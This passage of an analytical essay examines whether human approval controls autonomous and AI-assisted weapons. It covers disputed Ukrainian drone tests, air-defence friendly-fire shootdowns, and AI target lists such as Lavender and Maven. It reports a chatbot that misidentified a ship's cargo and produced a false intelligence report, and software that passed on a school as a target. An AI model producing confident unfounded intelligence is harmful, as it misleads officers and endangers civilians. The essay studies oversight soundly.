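That is a weak inference in a place where two armies were fighting. Artillery, a mine or another unit's drone could have killed the soldiers or wrecked the truck, perhaps before the test began. The published accounts mention no pictures of the spot from just before the launch and no drone wreckage beside the bodies. They also leave most of the ten drones unaccounted for. Even if one drone hit each soldier and another hit the truck, about seven crashed, missed or hit something the inspection did not find.

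The date is also a little odd. SOFX places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian forces were attacking Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a local counterattack, or either he or a reporter may have misremembered.

His boast that the drones would kill everything they saw is doubtful given the state of the technology. In summer 2024, the head of another Ukrainian drone company said that weak guidance algorithms were holding back machine vision, according to the Institute for the Study of War. But at least one of ten drones could still hit a truck even if each were unreliable.

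Officials have neither confirmed nor denied the test. *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that they did not answer the magazine's questions about it, although other officials told a news conference that humans make the final decision. UNITED24 Media calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that such a system has killed soldiers. The many articles about the test therefore rely on one source, and some make his account more definite than it was. Niles, for instance, changes "a couple of soldiers" to two.

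Kokhanovskyy had reasons to exaggerate autonomy, whereas sceptics of human-control claims usually suspect a maker of hiding it. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need people only at the last step, and that he would like to work without Ukraine's restriction. Tom's Hardware reports that officials at the event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies, so a story of a successful test could help his case.

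On the other hand, the admission exposed him to legal risk, because a machine set to kill everything it sees could also kill the wounded, soldiers trying to surrender, or Ukrainians who had strayed into the area. That risk makes it a little more believable that he ran some such test, but not that his drones caused the deaths, since he could sincerely believe they did and be wrong.

The test probably happened in some form, and it may have killed people. Before-and-after footage with verifiable times would greatly help to confirm this, as would matching fragments from the truck to one of the ten drones. Ukraine said that drone video confirmed every strike it counted in 2025, a standard this test could not have met.

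### Fedorov's drones in Crimea

Seven weeks later, Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Volodymyr Zelensky had dismissed after six months as Ukraine's defence minister, gave a similar account. In an interview on 30 July, he said that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses targets autonomously, with no radio connection to a pilot (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Kramer writes that the tests took place "in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea" and that the drone was not in mass production.

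Fedorov was far better placed than a single manufacturer to know what the armed forces were testing, and his account does not depend on Kokhanovskyy's. But he gave no date, model or number of strikes, and he did not say what the drones hit or whether anyone died. He had also campaigned for robotic warfare and listed this drone among the technologies he might work on in the private sector, so he too may have had an interest in making it sound impressive.

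If Fedorov is right, the ministry's claim that an operator makes the final decision on target selection was not true of every strike. The claim could still be true as a description of ordinary units, or as a rule that somebody exempted the tests from. Officials could clear this up by saying whether the claim covers experimental weapons.

His statement also makes the ministry's June explanation more puzzling. RBC-Ukraine's *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry* (2026) reports that the ministry was then crediting AI-equipped mid-range drones with helping to cut supply routes to Crimea. Either those drones already chose targets without a person, and Fedorov was describing a routine practice as experimental, or they did not, and the phrase "automatically designates the target" left out the operator. Nobody seems to have asked Fedorov or the ministry which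 it was.

### Whether approval before launch is enough

Defenders of these weapons can argue that the last human decision can come before launch. The crew of an older cruise missile could not call it back, yet few people would have described the missile as out of human control. Someone had chosen the target, considered who was nearby and accepted the consequences. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, notes that Tomahawk-type missiles already had an image-matching system in the 1980s, which compared the ground below the missile with stored pictures.

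The comparison works well for a lock-on drone. The pilot saw a truck and chose it, and the computer only finishes the approach.

The comparison with the Tomahawk works less well for the other two designs. The Tomahawk used its pictures to find a place that a planner had already picked, while a target-search drone uses its pictures to decide whether an unfamiliar object is a target. The person who launched the drone approved a description, but nobody looked at the particular object, such as a truck, that fits it.

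The danger in approving a description depends heavily on what else is in the area. Suppose that the Plover, the invented munition, recognises 95% of military trucks and mistakes 5% of civilian trucks for military ones. On a road with ten military trucks and one civilian truck, it would flag an average of 9.5 military trucks and 0.05 civilian ones, so about one flagged truck in 190 would be civilian. On a road with ten military trucks and 190 civilian ones, it would flag about 9.5 of each, so half of its possible targets would be civilian, even though the software is equally accurate on both roads. A commander can therefore exercise real control before launch only if they know which road it is.

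That knowledge also goes out of date. During the ten-minute flight that Kokhanovskyy described, a person on foot could walk about 800 metres into the area. Without a radio link during the flight, a drone that travels 200 kilometres at 150 km/h arrives 80 minutes after its crew could last intervene. A cruise missile may fly for as long, but a fixed target such as a bridge will still be there when it arrives.

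A target-search drone may also do less harm than an artillery barrage but, as with other loitering munitions, that comparison is fair only where the army would otherwise have fired the shells. An army normally shells a map square because it believes the enemy is there, whereas it can send a search drone to find out. Cheap search drones could therefore lead to attacks in places where nobody knew enough to justify a barrage. An attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 suggests the danger to civilians in cities. A Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) quotes Ukrainian experts who say it had autonomous targeting.

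Mako argues that the law requires human judgment about whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. A commander can make both judgments in advance for a known radar on an empty hill. But if the target is a truck the drone has yet to find, the commander can judge only the kinds of truck likely to be on the road being searched. Mako also points out that a drone with little or no data link may leave no operator log or video. In that case, nobody saw the target before or during the attack, and the army may never learn what the target was.

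## Air defence: firing automatically unless a person intervenes

An air defence crew rarely loses contact with its weapon, since the launcher is usually on the same ship or parked nearby. But an incoming missile can leave the crew only seconds to stop the weapon from firing. Many air defence systems therefore have a setting in which they fire unless a person stops them, and some proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons would exempt these systems. Governments have investigated cases in which air defences shot down airliners and friendly aircraft. Their findings cover what operators saw, how long they had and what they did, which is evidence rarely available for sentry guns or drones.

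### Settings on four systems

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) describe two general modes of operating air defence systems. In manual mode, the operator authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the system detects targets and fires at them within limits that people set beforehand, while the operator supervises.

| System | Setting that needs consent | Setting with only a veto |
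|---|---|---|
| Patriot, an American ground-based missile system | Semi-automatic mode: no launch unless an operator authorises it | Automatic mode: launches unless an operator halts it |
| Aegis, which links a warship's radars, computers and missiles | The captain decides to fire | An automatic mode for certain circumstances |
| Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for ships and bases | Manual mode | Automatic mode, within preset limits |
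| Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets | Unclear: the operator may have to accept the computer's plan | Unclear: the operator may only be able to override the plan |

The description of Patriot is the most reliable. It comes from John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the system in the late 1970s. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that the operator can also abort a missile in flight.

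The US Navy describes Aegis as a "total weapon system, from detection to kill", which doesn't make clear who approves a launch. The descriptions of Iron Dome that Bode and Watts quote come from campaigners, not its operators. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that people working with such systems could accept or override the computer's plan "in a matter of seconds", which covers both approving a launch and vetoing one. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots mentioned "an opportunity for a human override", which sounds like a veto.

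Official statements about Phalanx are also hard to interpret. British military doctrine describes an automatic mode in which the gun can destroy incoming rockets within "very limited parameters". Yet in November 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering a parliamentary question to the Ministry of Defence, said that even with Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". Both statements could be true if British crews did not use the automatic mode, or if "authorise" included switching that mode on, in which case we could not tell from his answer whether a person approved each attack.

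Bode and Watts argue that when a system works at machine speed, a requirement for consent can become a time-limited veto in practice. Several short-range weapons in their catalogue take about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it. An operator can't examine much in that time, whether the task is to approve the shot or to veto it. But if the operator freezes or looks away, the weapon fires in veto mode and not in consent mode.

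### The Tornado, March 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The battery was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The system then sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It received no answer, and the crew launched a missile.

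The summary does not specify which mode Patriot was in, but it describes the crew deciding to fire. They had about a minute to decide, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They lacked independent information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

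The inquiry also criticised the software's criteria. Programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, which made them broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded one of the codes that coalition aircraft used, but without power the Tornado's IFF might not have answered that code anyway.

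The crew had learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, without the crew having to spot the error. But waiting could have been fatal if the original classification had been correct, because the Tornado would have been a missile aimed at them.

The inquiry listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as one of the contributory factors. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself.

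The American investigation criticised the system less than the British one did. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The finding about the crew is compatible with the British one, which faulted the procedures themselves.

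### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Hawley reports that they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The software could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot.

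Standby was meant to require operators' consent before firing a weapon that otherwise gave them only a veto. It failed because the step that released the missile didn't look like approval of an attack. A log might well show that a person gave a command just before the launch. An investigator could mistake this for consent, but to consent, an operator must also know what mode the weapon is in.

An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch, because it thought there had been enough evidence to do so in time. Hawley considers this hindsight, and doubts that the crew ever knew they had engaged an F/A-18. The board evidently believed that the abort command was usable, but it is much less clear that the crew had any reason to use it, since they had just seen a ballistic missile on their screens.

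### Training crews to trust Patriot

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, also concluded that Patriot's operators had learned to trust its software, and described the operating protocol as "largely automatic". The board thought this protocol suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions in Iraq, where Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and a battery could be "very much alone" because air defence systems shared so little information. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

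Hawley traces the problem to the origins of the automatic mode. An engineer from one of the main contractors told him that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of other aircraft, where classification mistakes are much more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it gave crews guidance not to use automatic mode.

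During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic against Iraq's Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in each step of an engagement. The Army was confident after the war, and then reduced both the training and the experience of its crews. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said control officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

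After the 2003 accidents, the general responsible for Army air defence asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at supervising a machine that seldom needs them, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

American law has long required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences of this kind use lethal force. Nobody has clearly defined the requirement, and in Hawley's experience officials thought little more than a "warm body" at the console was enough to meet it. A government could therefore claim to comply even if its crews could only veto automatic firing.

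Hawley had warned the Army against the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he may be inclined to stress the causes he predicted. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also identified training to trust the system, and the three accounts together make a strong case that such training mattered.

The Army later taught crews to question the system's labels and added oversight of decisions to fire. The Air Force went further and barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. They let someone outside the battery refuse permission to fire, but a ballistic missile often arrives before the crew can ask. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at areas defended by Patriot in 2003, so nobody found out how much the restriction would have weakened the defence against them.

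### USS Vincennes, 1988

A person approved the missile launch that killed all 290 people aboard Iran Air flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. The captain decided to fire at 10:51, four minutes after the plane appeared on radar.

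According to the Pentagon's investigation, which Bode and Watts recount, Aegis performed as designed. Its data showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members told Captain Rogers it was descending. A change of track number seems to have contributed. Aegis first tracked the airliner as 4474, then automatically switched to 4131, the number another ship, USS Sides, was using. The number 4474 went to a US Navy A-6 landing on a carrier. Rogers did not know about the change, and anyone who looked up 4474 would have found the A-6. The officer supervising air defence could have checked the altitude on a display but didn't.

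This was a human error that the software made easier. It was the opposite of automation bias, because the crew would have done better to believe what the system showed. They had four minutes but did not check the reading that most clearly contradicted their theory. The Navy later spent seven years studying such errors and changed the Aegis displays.

The Sides received the same radar data through a data link, and its captain held fire because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". This is one of the few documented cases in which someone correctly declined to fire at a target that another crew attacked. The comparison is a little unfair to Rogers, whose ship was in a gunfight. He also had reason to fear waiting, because in May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark had watched an Iraqi jet for an hour without engaging it, and the jet's two missiles killed 37 sailors.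 The Navy then loosened its rules so that captains could fire sooner.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 over Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. The unit was using a Tor-M1, a vehicle-mounted short-range missile system with manual and automatic modes. The system can reportedly launch eight seconds after identifying a target.

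Iranian officials first denied that a missile had hit the aircraft, then blamed human error. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. In the Iranian account, the operator had about ten seconds to decide. He tried to get permission to fire but could not get through because the network was either jammed or busy. Iran's civil aviation authority later attributed the mistake partly to a misaligned launcher, which made the airliner seem to come from the wrong direction, and said the operator had fired without clearance.

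Bode and Watts infer that the Tor was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. If so, a person approved the attack. But the inference is open to doubt, because according to one description they quote, the Tor in automatic mode targets everything it does not recognise as friendly, so it would not have had to classify the airliner as a cruise missile. Hajizadeh's statement could also describe what the operator believed, whichever mode the Tor was in. The best evidence for manual mode is that Iranian officials consistently describe an operator making a choice, though they had an interest in blaming one man rather than the system.

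Orders required clearance before launch, but the Tor could fire without it. If it had needed a signal from headquarters to launch, it would not have fired when communications failed. It would also have been unable to fire at a real cruise missile whenever an enemy jammed the network, which is probably why armies are reluctant to build weapons that way.

The Tor's crew, like the Patriot battery in Kuwait, seem to have lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them. Whoever fired the Buk missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people, probably lacked one too. Their launcher was apparently operating without the separate radar and command vehicles that normally accompany it. It is uncertain how much of that engagement was automatic. In all three cases, better information from outside the unit could have helped more than a few extra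 seconds to look at the same radar symbol.

### Friendly fire in 2024 and 2026

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough.

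The investigators treated the launches as the captain's decision. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes their finding that the decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and reports that they criticised the crew for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology.

Much of that information was bad. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF system failed repeatedly during the cruise and that the watch team did not know it was faulty that night. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new shift had just taken over. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, and that the crew thought all friendly aircraft had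 already landed. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. The crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile, after Houthi forces had fired such missiles at the group that night.

Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a post on a naval history blog, says that one operator on board identified the jet from its radar emissions. The operator apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer system. The blog is a weaker source than the inquiry, but if it is right, an operator had independent evidence that the label was wrong, and it never reached the captain.

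The attempts to stop the attack were also too slow. After someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, the battle watch captain gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches came about a minute apart, so an order that late could not have prevented either launch. According to The War Zone, the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

The inquiry placed most of the blame on the captain, but the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. An officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, so other crews were relying on equipment with the same fault.

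The 2026 Iran war has not yet produced a comparable finding. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March, and all six aviators survived. US Central Command first said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake, which many readers would take to mean ground-launched missiles. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet. Swarajya's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Mistakenly Shot Down Three US F-15 Jets* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, says that a single pilot launched three missiles. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reports a claim by Iranian pilots that their own raid caused the confusion. If the early reports are right, a pilot fired on the F-15Es, not a ground-based system in automatic mode.

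### Whether control has become meaningless

Bode and Watts argue that air defence systems have made human control "meaningless" in some situations. They say the systems are too fast, complex and demanding for operators to deliberate, and that successive upgrades have made control less meaningful over time by passing more tasks to software. They think armies have thereby set an unspoken standard for how small a person's role may be, which could undermine a treaty requiring meaningful control. In their view, as well as having a way to abort, an operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the system's choice.

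The F/A-18 shootdown of 2003 supports Bode and Watts best, since the person who set off the launch did not realise they had done so. The Tornado shootdown also fits fairly well, because the missile crew's approval added little to the software's label. The Vincennes is a harder case for them, as its crew had accurate data and several minutes to act. Bode and Watts respond that blaming "human error" distracts from the way machines shape the choices people face, and the changed track number is a good example. But the captain of the Sides looked at the same radar data and made a better decision, so a mistake at a console does not by itself show that the person lacked meaningful control.

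The claim that human control has declined over time is also doubtful for Patriot. The Army advised against automatic mode in 1984 and adopted it in 1991, then had to ask the Air Force for permission to fire after the 2003 accidents. Software upgrades may steadily reduce a person's role, but orders can either reduce or restore it.

Defenders of automatic fire can point to the lives it saves. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had intercepted eight of the nine ballistic missiles it engaged in 2003, and probably the ninth. None of these missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. Such claims need checking. Official figures for 1991 credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put its overall success below 9%. Still, even a modest chance of stopping a warhead is worth having when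 nobody could approve the launch in time. This is a strong reason to use automatic mode during a missile attack, but a weaker one to leave it on between attacks, with thousands of friendly aircraft overhead.

Accidents are also rare, at least when measured per flight. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition flights, or one in 20,500. But those were two of only 11 engagements, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the resulting rate of 18% unacceptable. The two rates differ so much because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered real missiles. With nine real missiles, keeping mistakes to 1% of engagements would have required an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights. A pilot judging the risk of flying home needs the rate per flight, while an operator deciding whether to believe the next alert needs the rate per engagement.

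As defenders say, people made some of the errors, so the machines alone are not to blame. But this also weakens the claim that a person's approval keeps these weapons safe, because on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg the person who gave the approval was wrong.

### What a record of vetoes would need to contain

All the shootdowns above are failures, and governments rarely hold a public inquiry when a crew correctly refuses to fire, so these cases show how a veto can fail but not how often it works. Suppose two air defence units each shoot down two friendly aircraft during a war. In the first unit, the software proposed attacks on 20 friendly aircraft and the operators stopped 18. In the second, it proposed only two and the operators stopped neither. Both units have the same accident record, even though only the first unit's operators saved any aircraft.

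To tell them apart, a researcher would need a list of every engagement the software proposed or began, including those that ended without a shot. Each entry should give the mode, the time available, what the operator did and what the object turned out to be. The list must also include mistaken refusals, because a crew that stopped every attack would avoid hitting friendly aircraft but let every missile through. Simulator trials could supply some of this data more safely, provided false alarms were as rare and as plausible as in war.

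No armed force appears to have published such a record. The public evidence consists of anecdotes, most of them ambiguous. Hawley mentions reports of Patriot "close calls" in 1991, but doesn't say what prevented the shots. On 25 March 2003, after a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft, an American F-16 pilot fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery, so nobody knows whether the battery's crew would have held their fire.

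The Gettysburg incident may include one or two successful vetoes. The Washington Times says the second missile "deactivated before impact", which could mean that someone on the ship aborted it. But the crew of the targeted jet described the missile's motor burning out before it passed behind them and exploded in the water, which sounds more like a miss. Air Force Times also reports that the ship targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire. An operator may have recognised the mistake, or the aircraft may have landed or moved out of the way first. The Navy released the inquiry with heavy redactions, and the published accounts do not explain why the ship didn't fire at the third jet.

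## Target lists: what approval by a person has amounted to

An air defence crew has to decide before the missile arrives, but officers choosing targets for air strikes often have hours or days, because targets such as buildings don't move. They can also usually leave a doubtful target for later, so human approval ought to work better here than anywhere else. Armed forces increasingly use software to draw up their target lists, and they cite the officer who approves each strike as proof that people remain in control.

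### What the software does

Some software combines intelligence from many sources and only recommends people or places to strike. It is not an autonomous weapon system, because it cannot attack anything. An analyst may check the recommendation, a commander approves it, and a pilot or missile crew carries out the attack, so a person is in the loop.

The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, displays its results on a digital map. In an NPR interview reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*, the journalist Katrina Manson compares the display to Google Earth and says that more than 160 intelligence feeds supply it. No officer can read that many feeds, so the software largely determines which objects the officer sees and what labels they carry. The officer can refuse any target on the list, but has little reason to doubt a label if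 the evidence against it was never displayed.

The same software could also bring up contrary evidence that a tired analyst would miss. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that AI could improve targeting but argues that Israel has used its tools in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced harm to civilians.

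### Lavender

The best-known account of officers approving a machine's list comes from the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, described a program of the same name that marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who, according to the magazine, had served in the Gaza war and been directly involved with AI-generated targets. They said the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

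According to an extract published by Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to find out why it marked someone or examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and reported personally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, to check that the target was male. +972 reported an error rate of 10% for Lavender, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

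If that 10 percent error rate held for all 37,000 names on the list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that a target was male could save a woman marked by mistake, but not a man marked by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check every name in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Fifty analysts spending an hour on each name would have needed about 93 working days. A real check was therefore possible, but it would have meant far fewer strikes in the first weeks.

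The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of their own habit, not an average from a log. Common Dreams quotes a source, B., who said that verification took "just a few seconds", but B. may be the same officer. People who take their doubts to a magazine may also not be typical of their units. But these sources did the work themselves and had little to gain from describing their own carelessness.

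Abraham also cites a 2021 book by someone he identifies as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The author hoped technology would remove a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. He wrote this before anyone had accused the army of rubber-stamping, so it is good evidence that a senior officer saw approval partly as a delay. The book doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target in 2023.

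### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, published the reply it sent to the Guardian. The newspaper's copy, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), opens with a sentence missing from the IDF's version, which dismisses some of the claims as baseless and attributes others to a flawed understanding of Israeli directives and international law.

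The IDF begins its reply by accusing Hamas of using civilians as human shields and fighting from homes, hospitals, mosques, schools and UN facilities. The IDF says it strikes only military targets and operatives, follows the rules on proportionality and precautions, and investigates exceptional incidents.

On Lavender, the IDF denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It says the "system" is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". According to the IDF, information systems are only tools for analysts, who must under its directives verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law and any further Israeli restrictions.

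The IDF adds that members of an organised armed group, and people who directly participate in hostilities, are lawful targets, and that its policy on this did not change during the war. Its procedures require commanders to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, using the information they have beforehand. The IDF says it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive, and that it chooses munitions to suit the target and its surroundings. It defends unguided bombs as standard weapons that trained pilots release at a precisely calculated point, and says the clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

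The IDF's denial that any AI system identifies operatives directly contradicts +972, but much of the rest of its reply does not. Officers could still have treated a list of unconfirmed suspects as confirmed, which is roughly what +972's sources describe. The passage on independent examinations concerns what directives require, and the reply gives no review times, refusal rate or error rate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. Until then, the officers' testimony is the better evidence of what they did when approving targets, because the reply hardly addresses what they did.

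### American target lists in the Iran war

The United States used such software on a large scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials described a more modest role to The New York Times (2026), saying that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The two accounts may differ only over when a point of interest becomes a target.

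American officials have consistently described approval as a human decision. Newser, a news digest, reports them as saying that humans still approve all targets. In September, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, reported that Pentagon officials stressed that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes. Nobody has produced evidence that software ordered a strike in Iran, so these statements are probably true, but they do not show how much the commanders checked.

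A hearing on 16 September before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, covered the pace of targeting, among other subjects. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses from campaign groups, research institutes and a university, none of whom represented the Pentagon. Their testimony is informed opinion about the risk and does not measure how fast American officers were working. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

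### A false report about a Chinese ship

One wartime error is known because people caught it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, describes an intelligence report that circulated that spring and claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapon programme.

According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board, when officials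 looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment. The US planned to board the ship, not strike it, but a false report could reach a target list in the same way.

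The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. A raw chatbot answer might have made a senior officer suspicious, but a report in the usual format looked like the work of a person who had checked the sources. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating (2026) that bad analysts have always failed to question where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the data's origin. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research that found people using language models spend less and less time checking the results. This form of automation bias could affect the analyst before a commander sees the report.

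### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. The US government had not formally accepted responsibility by late September, although the head of Central Command had testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

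Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation. Reuters (2026) reported it in March, citing two sources, and several other outlets have since added detail. The school shared a block with buildings used by the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security considers those buildings a lawful target, but American records still labelled the school as military too. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

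The evidence about AI's role is weaker. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven included the school among its recommended targets and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. These sources were well placed to know, but they were anonymous and the review was unpublished. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to human failings. Both accounts could be right if people left a false label in the database and Maven passed it on.

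Nobody has shown that the strike would have been avoided without AI. The false label was older than the war, and slower human reviews had already missed it. But Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut the time needed to propose targets from hours to minutes. Someone might have noticed the school during those hours. A person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post (2026) that there was at first "some confusion" about why the site was on the list.

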